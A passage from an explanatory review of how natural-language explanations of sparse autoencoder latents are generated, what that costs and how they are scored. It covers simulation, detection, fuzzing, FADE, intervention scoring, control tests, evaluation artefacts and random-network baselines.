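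He and colleagues picked both cases to illustrate the strengths of their method, so the cases don't show how common such errors are. The successful sentences don't fully confirm the new explanations either. "Hates" appears three times in the film sentence, always inside a title, so it's unclear whether the titles matter. Testing a sentence without a title, such as "She hates Mondays", would help settle this.

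### Explainers trained for the task

He and colleagues turned this kind of check into a training method. Their explainer, also called SAEExplainer, reads no examples. Its prompt contains a placeholder, and the researchers add the latent's decoder direction v to the explainer's own activations h at that position:

$$h' = h + \frac{\lVert h \rVert}{\lVert v \rVert}\,v$$

The fraction scales the direction to the length of the activations it joins. The explainer has to be a version of the model under study so that the dimensions match.

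The explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's explanations. It then writes several candidate explanations for each latent in a new set. Another language model writes texts to fit each candidate, and the researchers run those texts through the model under study. A candidate's score is the latent's highest activation on any of its texts. The researchers train the explainer to prefer the best candidate to a worse one, then repeat the process with new candidates. For one latent, the explanation changed from naval ships and their specifications to the building and commissioning of ships, particularly for the Royal Navy. None of the texts written from the original explanation activated the latent, but all those written from the final one did.

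The comparison covered two layers in each of three models. The competitors were Neuronpedia explanations by GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Activation Oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about activations. In all six settings, texts based on SAEExplainer's explanations activated the latent more often than those of the best competitor, by 2.7 to 9.3 percentage points. The success rates ranged from 27 to 58 per cent, so texts based on many of the explanations still failed to activate the latent.

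An improvement on this test is unsurprising, because training rewarded almost the same thing. SAEExplainer scored highest in five of the six settings on how well an explanation reflects the latent's effect on output. This result is more persuasive, because training didn't reward that directly.

One weakness of the reward is that only the best text counts. If the ingredient latent fires most strongly on apples, "apples in an ingredient list" would earn at least as high a reward as the more accurate "items in an ingredient list". The method therefore favours explanations that name something the latent certainly fires on, even if they omit most of the other things it fires on.

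*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also inserts the decoder direction into a language model, but trains that model only to imitate existing explanations. The training data were up to 48,000 Neuronpedia explanations per autoencoder, filtered for quality by a language model. Once trained, SAEVerbalizer can explain new latents without running any text through the model under study, including latents from a different autoencoder on the same layer.

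Meng and colleagues had a language model judge whether the trained model's explanations agreed with Neuronpedia's. The best version, built on Gemma 3 27B, agreed for 52 per cent of 1,000 new latents, compared with 1.6 per cent before training. On 1,000 latents that had passed a stricter quality filter, it agreed for 56 per cent. Versions built on the 1B model never exceeded 20 per cent on either set.

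Meng and colleagues acknowledge that agreement with Neuronpedia doesn't show that an explanation is correct. In one of their examples, Neuronpedia's explanation is "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and SAEVerbalizer's is "forever", the word on which the latent consistently fires most strongly. A judge might count this as a disagreement even though SAEVerbalizer's explanation is better. The two explanations can also agree and both be wrong, because a model trained to imitate Neuronpedia may learn to repeat its mistakes.

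Both trained explainers start from the decoder direction, but the encoder determines when a latent fires. For example, the Gemma latent that fires on words starting with "s" but not on "short" may well have a decoder direction that looks like "starts with S", with no sign of the exception. SAEExplainer's training does use real activations, but it counts only the best text, so a text about "short" that failed to activate the latent would not lower the score.

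Agents address this more directly by running experiments on each latent. Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) built SAGE, an agent that proposes an explanation, tests it against the latent's activations and revises it. The agent whose interpretations people rated in *From Input to Output* is another example. A careful human labeller does the same by testing passages about an apple on a train and flour in a recipe. The method's value depends on whether the agent can think of good test passages. EleutherAI warned in 2024 that models were not good at writing text that almost fits a concept, which these tests need.

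### What it costs

Testing explanations costs far more than writing them. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million latents with Llama 70B costs $200. Scoring the explanations by both detection and fuzzing, with 100 examples each, would cost about $12,600 with the same model. The table scales their prices to an autoencoder with 16,384 latents and adds an estimate for a human labeller, which assumes five minutes per latent. All the totals are calculations.

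| Task | Cost for 16,384 latents |
|---|---|
| Writing explanations with Llama 70B | about $3 |
| Detection and fuzzing with Llama 70B | about $210 |
| Detection and fuzzing with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about $1,900 |
| Predicting activations token by token with Llama 70B | about $3,100 |
| Predicting activations token by token with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about $36,000 |
| A person labelling by hand, at five minutes each | about 1,365 hours |

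EleutherAI's estimates from July 2024 are lower, probably in part because its prices for scoring cover only five examples per latent. Interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 latents with its pipeline would have cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or about $14 or $93 for 16,384 latents. Trained explainers make each new latent cheaper to explain but cost more to set up. SAEExplainer needs extra computation for training, and Meng and colleagues describe their filtered training data as expensive to produce.

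The human estimate is optimistic because five minutes is enough to read some examples and write a phrase, but not to try new passages or bring in a second rater. At half an hour each, the same 16,384 latents would take 8,192 hours, or about four years of full-time work.

The cost of a better explainer matters little in a specialised field. At EleutherAI's 2024 prices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about 20 times as expensive as GPT-4o mini, but it could have explained all 16,384 latents for about $56. A radiologist spending half an hour on each latent would need more than a working week for only 100 of them.

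## How explanations are scored

An explanation usually gets a high score if a scorer can use it to predict where the latent is active. This task has several versions, and the same explanation can score 0.97 on one and 0.19 on another. The score depends largely on how exact the predictions have to be and which negative examples the researchers include.

### Simulation

Bills and colleagues introduced the oldest version, simulation, for neurons. The scorer predicts the activation on every token of a passage, and the score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations a and the predicted ones p:

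$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2 \; \sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages. The result is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the activations, and about 0 if the two are unrelated.

Take the imaginary latent that fires on items in ingredient lists, and a recipe that begins "2 large apples, flour, butter". On the five tokens up to "flour", the activations are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A scorer with the explanation "names of fruit" predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0. Both sets average 2, so the deviations from the average are −2, −2, 6, −2, 0 and −2, −2, 8, −2, −2. Their products add up to 60, and their squares to 48 and 80:

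$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{48 \times 80}} \approx 0.97$$

The scorer missed the flour, the one token that shows the explanation is wrong, but the score is still nearly perfect because strong activations dominate the correlation. If the scorer had predicted 10 for both the apples and the flour, it would have found every active token but scored only 0.79.

Simulation also takes a lot of compute, so researchers usually run it on only a few passages, some that activate the unit most strongly and some drawn at random. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) shows how easily a wrong explanation can pass. For example, a neuron might fire only on "2000" but have the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001", and be tested on the five passages that activate it most strongly and five random ones. If one text in 1,000 mentions 2001, there is about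 a 0.5 per cent chance that any of the five random passages will mention it. Otherwise, the explanation can get a perfect score even though the neuron ignores 2001.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that whether a latent fires matters more than how strongly, because latents are so rarely active. They therefore treat an explanation as a classifier, a rule that sorts text by whether the latent is active on it. In both detection and fuzzing, the scorer reads five passages at a time and answers 1 or 0 for each. In fuzzing, each passage has marked tokens, but in some passages the wrong tokens are marked, and the scorer should answer 1 only if every marked token fits the explanation.

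Detection is less demanding than fuzzing because the scorer doesn't need to know which token activates the latent. In fuzzing, an explanation that names the right kind of token but leaves out the context can still score well. The number of marks can also reveal which passages are wrongly marked. In some of the test sets examined in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), those passages had about twice as many marks as the others.

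Both tasks produce four counts. True positives (TP) are positive examples that the scorer accepts, and false negatives (FN) are positives that it rejects. False positives (FP) are negative examples that it accepts, and true negatives (TN) are those it rejects. Researchers summarise them in several ways:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

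$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

Precision and recall swap places depending on whether the latent predicts the concept or the explanation predicts the latent, so they are easy to mix up. When the imaginary latent labelled "names of fruit" is used to detect fruit names, its recall is 20 per cent (200 of 1,000 fruit names) and its precision is 40 per cent (200 of 500 activations). The explanation has a recall of 40 per cent and a precision of 20 per cent when it is used to predict the latent. F1 is 0.27 in both cases. Studies of protein models often use a version of F1 with an adjusted recall, so their figures aren't directly comparable with standard F1 scores.

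### What the negative examples decide

Suppose a latent fires only on passages about the dosing of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, and the explainer describes the latent as "mentions of medicines". The scorer reads 50 positive and 50 negative examples. The table shows what might happen with two sets of negatives.

| | Random passages as negatives | Passages about other drugs as negatives |
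|---|---|---|
| Positives accepted | 48 of 50 | 48 of 50 |
| Negatives wrongly accepted | 2 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Recall | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.52 |
| F1 | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.96 | 0.53 |

Both columns use the same explanation, "mentions of medicines", and the same scorer. The explanation scores very well when the negatives are random passages, which are about football or mortgages. Its balanced accuracy falls almost to 0.5, the value for guessing, when the negatives are other drug passages.

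F1 also falls, to 0.67, but that can look like a good score without a baseline. On a set with equal numbers of positives and negatives, a scorer that always answers yes has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A coin flip gets 0.50. The explanation in the right-hand column therefore scores well above a coin flip on F1, but no better than a scorer that accepts everything. Balanced accuracy is easier to interpret because it is 0.5 for both of these useless scorers.

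Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that random negatives can't show whether a latent fires on a token everywhere or only in a particular context, because the token rarely appears in them. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports detection scores on random and harder negatives separately. The harder negatives are drawn from passages for latents with similar decoder directions, excluding any on which the latent under study is active. In that study, two language models also score each other's explanations.

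### Rare latents

Even with the good result in the left-hand column, using the explanation to search a large body of text could return mostly false positives. Suppose 1 passage in 1,000 is about warfarin dosing. Among 100,000 passages, the scorer would accept 96 of the 100 positives and 4 per cent of the 99,900 negatives, which is 3,996 passages. Only 96 of the 4,092 accepted passages would be positive, so precision would be about 2 per cent. Balanced accuracy would still be 0.96, because it doesn't depend on how common the positives are.

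Most latents are rarer than this. More random negatives would help, but the usual sample sizes are too small. Even if the scorer makes no mistakes on 100 random negatives, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3 per cent, and its precision on rare positives could be very low.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) compares 18 ways of turning predictions into a score. In its example, a neuron fires on pictures of pets. Across six pictures, showing two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, the explanation "animal" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.5, while "dog" has perfect precision but a recall of 0.67. A score based only on recall therefore rates "animal" as highly as the correct explanation, "pet", and one based only on precision does the same for "dog".

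They then damaged correct labels, either by removing half at random or by adding false ones. A reliable score should drop in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union (true positives divided by the sum of true positives, false positives and false negatives) and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall failed, as did correlation measured on the usual mix of top and random passages.

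AUROC, a common score in this field, also failed. It is the probability that a randomly chosen positive gets a higher value than a randomly chosen negative, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For yes-or-no predictions, it equals balanced accuracy. If 1 passage in 1,000 fits a concept, adding an equal number of false positive labels lowers precision from 1 to 0.5 but AUROC only from 1 to 0.9995.

F1 passed these checks even though it was misleading in the warfarin example. The checks test whether a score falls when the labels get worse, and F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.67, but they don't test whether a reader can tell how bad 0.67 is. Oikarinen and colleagues describe passing as necessary but not sufficient.

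Another way to deal with rarity is to start from text that fits the explanation and measure how often the unit fires on it. Huang and colleagues did this for 300 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, the top 0.6 per cent of those that Bills and colleagues published. For each explanation, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted it, and the researchers put each one in a sentence and ran the sentence through GPT-2 XL. They also searched a large body of text for whatever activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether it fitted the explanation.

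The explanations had an average precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, for an F1 of 0.56. A neuron described as "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. The correlation between simulation score and F1 for these explanations was −0.1. Since all the simulation scores lay between 0.8 and 1, even a good measure might have shown only a weak correlation, but the narrow range doesn't explain the low precision.

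### Surprisal and embedding

Paulo and colleagues also tried two scores that need no yes-or-no answers. In surprisal scoring, a language model works out how probable a passage x is after reading the explanation z, and how probable it is after reading a stock phrase z̃, "Various unrelated sentences". The difference is the value of the explanation for that passage:

$$v(x) = \log p(x \mid z) - \log p(x \mid \tilde z)$$

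For example, the explanation "mentions of medicines" might raise the log probability of a passage about warfarin from −70 to −62, giving a value of 8, and lower that of a football report from −65 to −66, giving a value of −1. The score is the AUROC of these values, so it is high if positives usually have higher values than negatives.

In embedding scoring, a small model turns the explanation and each passage into vectors, much as a search engine does with a query and documents. The score is the AUROC of the cosine similarity between the explanation's vector and each passage's vector. Scoring 100,000 latents this way with a 400-million-parameter model would cost about $50. A 7-billion-parameter model gave similar scores.

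Both methods compare the explanation with the passage as a whole, so they work best for latents that respond to a topic. An explanation about grammar or punctuation often has little in common with the passages it correctly describes.

### Where the scores disagree

Paulo and colleagues computed all five scores for 800 explanations of latents in Gemma 2 9B. The table gives the Spearman correlations, which measure how similarly two scores rank the explanations.

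| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 |

Fuzzing scores correlate with simulation scores because both methods depend on picking out the right tokens. Embedding and surprisal scores also correlate with each other, since both depend on the passage as a whole. Detection correlates fairly well with fuzzing, embedding and surprisal, but less well with simulation.

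Differences between an explanation's scores can show what is wrong with the explanation. The explanation "Verbs that link a subject to additional information" scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection. In fuzzing, the scorer could see that a marked "is" fitted the explanation. In detection, which has no marks, the explanation was useless because nearly every passage contains such a verb. Another explanation, that the latent fires on web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation, because in simulation the scorer had to predict which parts of the address were active.

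An explanation that mentioned logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation. The scorer correctly predicted that the latent would fire on "plus" in a sentence about installation costs. The explanation scored only 0.43 on embedding, because that sentence doesn't resemble a description of conjunctions. A vague explanation about words that indicate movement or progression scored 0.74 on embedding, because most of the positive examples mentioned motion, but 0.04 on simulation, because the scorer picked the wrong words.

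Agreement between the five scores is weaker evidence than it looks. All five used the same kind of random negatives, so an explanation such as "mentions of medicines" would probably do well on every one. Fuzzing, detection and simulation also used the same scorer, Llama 3.1 70B, so its mistakes could affect all three.

Paulo and colleagues also had people rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 explanations fitted particular passages. The ratings correlated at 0.69 with fuzzing, 0.60 with simulation and 0.59 with detection, but only at 0.34 with surprisal and 0.32 with embedding. This is a reason to prefer fuzzing and detection when money is short, but it doesn't show that they give low scores to explanations that are too broad, because people who see only passages where the latent fires would also accept a broad explanation such as "mentions of medicines".

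A score depends on the scorer as well as the explanation. For the same explanations, the median fuzzing score was 0.76 with Llama 70B and 0.70 with Llama 8B. In a specialised field, a correct explanation could score lower because the scorer lacks the relevant knowledge. For example, "Dosing of vitamin K antagonists" describes the warfarin latent well, but a scorer that can't identify warfarin as one of these drugs would reject the positive examples.

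Vague wording adds to the problem. Huang and colleagues found that more than 30 per cent of the neuron explanations from Bills and colleagues contained "related to". Given the explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items", one scorer might accept a passage about lasagne and another might reject it, because the explanation doesn't specify which foods count as related.

### FADE and sensitivity

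A single score doesn't show whether an explanation is too broad, too narrow or about a latent with several meanings. Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, therefore use four separate measures:

- Clarity is whether new text written from the explanation activates the latent more than random text does.
- Responsiveness is whether natural text that fits the explanation activates the latent more than natural text that doesn't.
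- Purity is whether the strongest activations in natural text are reserved for text that fits.
- Faithfulness is whether changing the latent makes the model write about the concept.

To score clarity, a language model writes passages to fit the explanation. To score responsiveness and purity, it rates natural passages from different activation levels as expressing the concept clearly, partly or not at all. Puri and colleagues drop the "partly" cases, which are also the hardest to judge. GPT-4o mini, their usual rater, agreed with GPT-4o on 93 per cent of the passages that GPT-4o rated "not at all" and 79 per cent of those it rated "clearly", but on only 45 per cent of those it rated "partly".

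Clarity and responsiveness both use the absolute Gini coefficient, which is AUROC rescaled so that chance is 0:

$$G = \lvert 2 \times \text{AUROC} - 1 \rvert$$

Purity is the average precision. Researchers rank the rated passages by activation and move down the list, recording precision p and recall r at each step j:

$$AP = \sum_j (r_j - r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

If only the first- and third-ranked passages match, the average precision is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × ⅔, or 0.83. In this calculation, the latent's activation is the predictor and the concept is the target.

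Puri and colleagues describe a latent that fires on the expression "under someone's belt", as in "with two wins under their belt", but was labelled only "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages with strong activations did contain the word. Clarity was low because text written from the label alone was about ordinary belts. The label "mentions of medicines" would probably produce the same pattern for the warfarin latent. Another latent had low purity because its label described its main meaning but not the others.

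Puri and colleagues compared Neuronpedia's labels with labels from their own improved pipeline. The next table gives average results for 1,000 latents from each of two Gemma 2 2B autoencoders, one with about 16,000 latents and one with about 65,000.

| Latents and labels | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000, Neuronpedia | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 16,000, improved | 0.57 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
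| 65,000, Neuronpedia | 0.29 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.13 |
| 65,000, improved | 0.46 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.15 |

Labels for the larger autoencoder did worse on every measure. Paulo and colleagues found the opposite in Gemma 2 9B, where median detection accuracy rose from 0.70 with 16,000 latents to 0.74 with 131,000. The two studies used different models and labels, but the tests may also explain part of the contradiction. Larger autoencoders tend to have more specific latents. The text that activates a specific latent is easy to tell apart from random text, which raises detection scores. However, text produced from a loose label seldom activates a very specific latent, which lowers clarity.

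High simulation scores were also a poor guide to purity. Puri and colleagues examined descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer whose developers had trained it on descriptions with high simulation scores. The 10 per cent of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and were worse than average on purity.

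Low clarity can still mean either a bad explanation or a bad latent. Tian and colleagues' test can help show which, because its new passages are based on the latent's positive examples rather than on an explanation. If most of these passages activate the latent (high sensitivity) but clarity is low, the problem is probably the explanation, as it would be for the warfarin latent. If both are low, a better explanation may not help, because the latent is unreliable.

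When Tian and colleagues added automatically written explanations to the prompt, the new passages were less likely to activate the latents. They attributed this to overly general explanations. Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with the automated interpretability score, so neither can replace the other. Latents with high sensitivity and low interpretability scores mostly looked interpretable when the researchers read the examples, which suggests that the scoring was flawed.

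Each latent's estimate is rough because it is based on only ten passages. A latent that fires on 70 per cent of similar text would score 0.5 or lower about 15 per cent of the time. Some of the 82 latents that Tian and colleagues counted as insensitive may therefore have scored low by chance.

### Testing what a latent does

An explanation can predict a latent's activations perfectly without describing what the latent is for. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help the model count sentences. The explanation "full stops" would get the same score in both cases, because the neuron would fire on the same tokens.

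Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons had the effects that their explanations suggested. In one example, they run the model on the prompt "The year after 2000 is" and record the value of a neuron with the explanation "years". They then run the model on "The year after 2023 is", but replace the neuron's value with the recorded one. If the model uses this neuron to represent the year in the prompt, its answer should change from 2024 to 2001.

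The tests covered concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, and swapped whole groups of neurons. On most tasks, with numbers the exception, choosing the neurons with the highest-scoring explanations for a concept was no better than choosing neurons at random. Choosing neurons whose activations closely followed the concept in the test prompts worked much better, so the layers contained neurons with the right effects, but the explanations were a poor way to find them. Changing a single neuron did not change the answer in the expected way in any task. Huang and colleagues suspect that neurons are the wrong unit to study, so the result may not carry over to sparse autoencoder latents.

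Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, tests the effects of latents. The researchers take 30 prompts that end at the first token on which the latent fires. For each one, the model writes up to eight more tokens normally and up to eight with the latent strengthened. A scorer then estimates how probable the explanation z is as a description of each continuation. If i is a continuation with the intervention and g is a normal one, the score is the average difference over prompts x:

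$$S = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,\mathbb{E}_i[\log p(z \mid i)] - \mathbb{E}_g[\log p(z \mid g)]\,\big]$$

If the scorer gives "fruits and vegetables" a probability of 0.01 after the normal continuation and 0.04 after the one written with the latent strengthened, that prompt contributes log 4, or about 1.4. A strong enough intervention can make a model write the same thing every time, which is easy to describe, so the researchers compare latents only at the same intervention strength. They measure strength by how much the intervention changes the model's next-token probabilities.

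Intervention scoring is meant for latents like the one for words about reputation, which had a detection score of only 0.6. In the same layer of Gemma 2 9B, latents from the trained autoencoder scored higher than random directions, and real explanations scored higher than shuffled ones. Many latents with poor fuzzing scores had effects the explainer could describe. But the correlation between fuzzing and intervention scores was only slightly negative, so a poor fuzzing score doesn't mean an output explanation will work. In early layers, intervention scores were low for nearly all latents.

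FADE's faithfulness measure uses a similar test. The model continues random passages while the researchers multiply the latent's activation (or, for sparse autoencoders, its highest recorded activation) by various factors. R is the share of continuations that express the concept at each factor, and R₀ is the share with the latent set to zero:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(\max(R) - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

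If 2 per cent of continuations express the concept with the latent at zero, the typical score of 0.17 means that about 19 per cent do so at the best factor. In one comparison, labels based on the tokens a latent promotes scored 0.29 and labels based on its strongest examples scored 0.21, but the promoted-token labels did worse on the other three measures. The test does not measure whether the altered text still makes sense, and it does not count a unit's suppression of a concept towards the score.

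Strengthening a latent far beyond its usual value shows what it can do, but not necessarily what it does in normal use. Setting it to zero on text where it is active is a better test of its normal effect. In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026), the latents tested mostly promote variants of one word, such as "trust" and "distrust". The researchers removed each one where it was most active, and compared the effect with removing another latent that fired at the same position but promoted no coherent set of tokens. Removing the tested latent changed the next-token scores more in 88 to 100 per cent of pairs, depending on the model and layer.

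By Liu and Deng's criteria, which depend on chosen thresholds, only about a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models promoted a coherent set of tokens. They argue that other latents may instead change which tokens the next layer attends to. Explanations that describe what activates a latent or list the tokens it promotes would not describe that effect.

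## Control tests and what a high score can mean

A high score is supposed to mean that the explanation helped the scorer predict the latent. A control test checks this by removing or replacing the explanation and keeping everything else the same. Suppose a scorer classifies 85 per cent of passages correctly with the explanation "items in an ingredient list". If it does just as well with "Arabic script", the explanation of a different latent, it must be relying on something else, and the 85 per cent isn't evidence for either explanation.

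The shuffled-explanation control gives each latent another latent's explanation. When Paulo and colleagues tried random explanations, accuracy fell to 0.51, so their scorer had been using the real ones. Another control, the explanation-free rule, answers each item from how it was built, such as where the marks are placed in fuzzing. Its score shows how high a score is possible without knowing anything about the latent.

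As a control, researchers can also randomise the model's weights before training the autoencoder. A high score may still be good evidence that an explanation is accurate, because a latent from a random network can fire on something easy to describe. But if explanations score as well for random networks as for trained ones, a high score doesn't show that the autoencoder has found anything the trained network learned.

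### A rule that looks only at the marks

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, a preprint by Xupeng Chen, shows that a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher on fuzzing than a language model. Chen took the 1,001 fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia for 500 randomly chosen latents of GPT-2 small. In all but one run, the scorer was Gemini 2.0 Flash or Llama 3.1 70B. The scorers' balanced accuracy averaged 0.838. The rule, which answers "yes" whenever the centre token of the passage is marked, scored 0.979.

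The rule works because of how Neuronpedia's software prepares the items. It crops each positive example to 17 tokens around the latent's strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3 per cent of cases. It then marks every token with at least 0.3 times the peak activation, so the peak always gets a mark. A negative example has no active tokens, so the software chooses tokens to mark at random. However, it restarts its random number generator from the same seed each time, so the marks land in the same places in every negative example of a latent, and those places almost never include the centre. For the imaginary ingredient latent, four items might look like this:

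| Passage | Positions of the marks | Rule's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, peak on "apples" | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| Recipe, peak on "pears" | 9, 12 | Yes | Yes |
| Football report | 2, 5, 11, 16 | No | No |
| Mortgage advice | 2, 5, 11, 16 | No | No |

A rule that only counts the marks scored 0.969, because negatives have 3.6 on average and positives have 1.9.

How well such a rule can do depends on how unevenly the cue is spread. If the cue appears in a share p₊ of the positives and p₋ of the negatives, a rule that answers "yes" when it sees the cue has a balanced accuracy of

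$$\text{BA} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 + p_+ - p_-)$$

The score is 0.5 when the cue is equally common in positive and negative examples. Recent versions of Delphi don't centre the passages by default, but they always mark the 25th of the 32 tokens in a negative example. In items that Chen built with Delphi's code, only 4.3 per cent of positives had a mark there. A rule that answers "yes" when the 25th token has no mark therefore scores ½ (1 + 0.957 − 0), or about 0.98.

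Newer Neuronpedia runs for Gemma 2 2B use longer passages in which the peak can fall anywhere, and the centre rule scored only 0.552 on them. The counting rule still scored 0.981, compared with 0.794 for the language-model scorers, though this comparison covers only 27 runs on 12 latents.

Simulation has a similar problem. In the files that OpenAI released with its neuron explanations, the five passages that activate each neuron most come first. On a sample of 400 neurons, predicting activity throughout those five passages and nowhere else gave a correlation of 0.227, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's simulations. GPT-4 didn't see the passages in order, so it can't have used their order as a cue. But a scorer could beat GPT-4 by guessing which passages are active, without knowing anything about individual tokens.

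### Whether the scorers use the cue

The figure of 0.979 depends on marks that Chen rebuilt from the version of the code that probably produced them, because Neuronpedia doesn't store them. If the negatives' marks were in random places, about one negative in five would have a mark on the centre token (3.6 marks among 17 tokens), and the rule would score 0.880. It would beat the scorers on only 523 of the 1,001 runs, which isn't a significant lead. The counting rule is safer because it doesn't depend on where the negatives' marks are.

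The scorers also showed little sign of following the centre cue. In the runs for another 50 latents, the cue pointed to the wrong answer on only 16 items per scorer: 11 positives with an unmarked centre and 5 negatives with a marked one. Three scorers each accepted 9 or 10 of those positives and rejected all 5 negatives. Sixteen items are too few to settle the question, and the scorers tended to be more accurate on latents where the counting rule also did well (a rank correlation of about 0.3). They may have noticed the number of marks, or some latents may fire more sharply and be easier for both the scorers and the rule.

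To remove the position cue, Chen cut new 64-token passages from web text. For each of 49 latents, about half the passages contained an activation at a random position and the rest were random text. The main scorer was Jev, a commercial model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The table gives average simulation correlations. The centre rule predicts activity only on the centre token.

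| | Neuronpedia's crops | New passages |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, real explanation | 0.478 | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | – | 0.013 |
| Centre rule | about 0.72 | 0.003 |

Jev's score of 0.331 on the new passages is better evidence for the explanations than its 0.478 on the crops. On the crops, a rule that never reads the explanation scores much higher than Jev. On the new passages, the best fixed position, chosen with hindsight, scores only 0.015, and Jev scores close to zero when given the wrong explanation. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, scoring 0.194 with real explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones. The explanations therefore contain information about the latents. The drop in Jev's score between the crops and the new passages doesn't measure the effect of the cue, because the new passages were also longer and contained a larger share of random text.

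A cue that raised every latent's score by the same amount would not change the ranking of the latents. Chen decided in advance how to test whether the cue changed the ranking. It would count as harmful if Jev's scores on the crops correlated more strongly with the centre rule's scores than with Jev's scores on the new passages. The rank correlations were 0.512 with the centre rule and 0.732 with the new passages, so the test did not show that the cue changes the ranking. The test could have missed a moderate effect, because when Chen applied it to artificial scores, it detected a problem only once the cue had a weight of about 0.6 in the mixture.

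The cue is a bigger problem if researchers train a scorer on such items. Chen trained a small model on the crops to predict which tokens are active. On new latents, it reached a correlation of 0.526 when trained with explanations and 0.438 when trained without them. The version trained with explanations fell to 0.193 on the new passages.

### Test examples the explainer has already seen

A score can also be too high because the explainer saw some of the test examples. Delphi restarts its random number generator from the same seed when it picks examples for the explainer and again when it picks them for the test. In the version Chen examined, 10 of the 50 test examples for every latent had appeared in the explainer's prompt.

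Testing an explanation on examples the explainer has already seen favours explanations that fit those examples too closely. Suppose an explainer is shown apples, pears and bananas and writes "names of fruit", which fits all of those examples but only half of the latent's other positive examples. If 10 of the 50 positive test examples are repeats, a scorer using the explanation would identify those 10 and about 20 of the other 40. The measured recall would be 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent on new text. Chen found the overlap while copying Delphi's sampling procedure and did not measure its effect on published scores.

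### Random networks also get high scores

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead compared autoencoders trained on normal and randomised Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three randomised versions. The first had the model's weights from before training. The second had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. The third was the same as the second but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the input. As a control that should fail, they also replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise every time the token appeared. Llama 3.1 70B explained and scored 100 latents from each autoencoder.

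In the largest model, the fuzzing AUROCs of the random and trained networks overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. Detection gave similar results, and so did a smaller set of autoencoders trained on ten times as much text. In the smallest models, the random networks scored relatively low. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, whose automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

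Random networks can score well because they still turn the same token into the same vector every time, which lets an autoencoder pick out single tokens. One latent fired on "papers" and another on "small". A third fired on "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, and the explainer described it as firing on nouns for people or entities with authority over something. The random network had no representation of authority, so the explainer had attributed a meaning to a latent that only detected a string of letters.

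To measure how far a latent depends on single tokens, Heap and colleagues used the entropy of its activation:

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \log q_i$$

Here q_i is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token i in its strongest examples. H is zero if the latent fires on only one token, and about 2.1 (the natural logarithm of 8) if it splits its activation equally among eight. In the trained model, entropy rose in later layers. In the random networks it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way, and latents with higher entropy tended to have worse scores. Only the trained model had latents that fired on many different tokens and still had explanations that scored well, a difference that the average score does not show.

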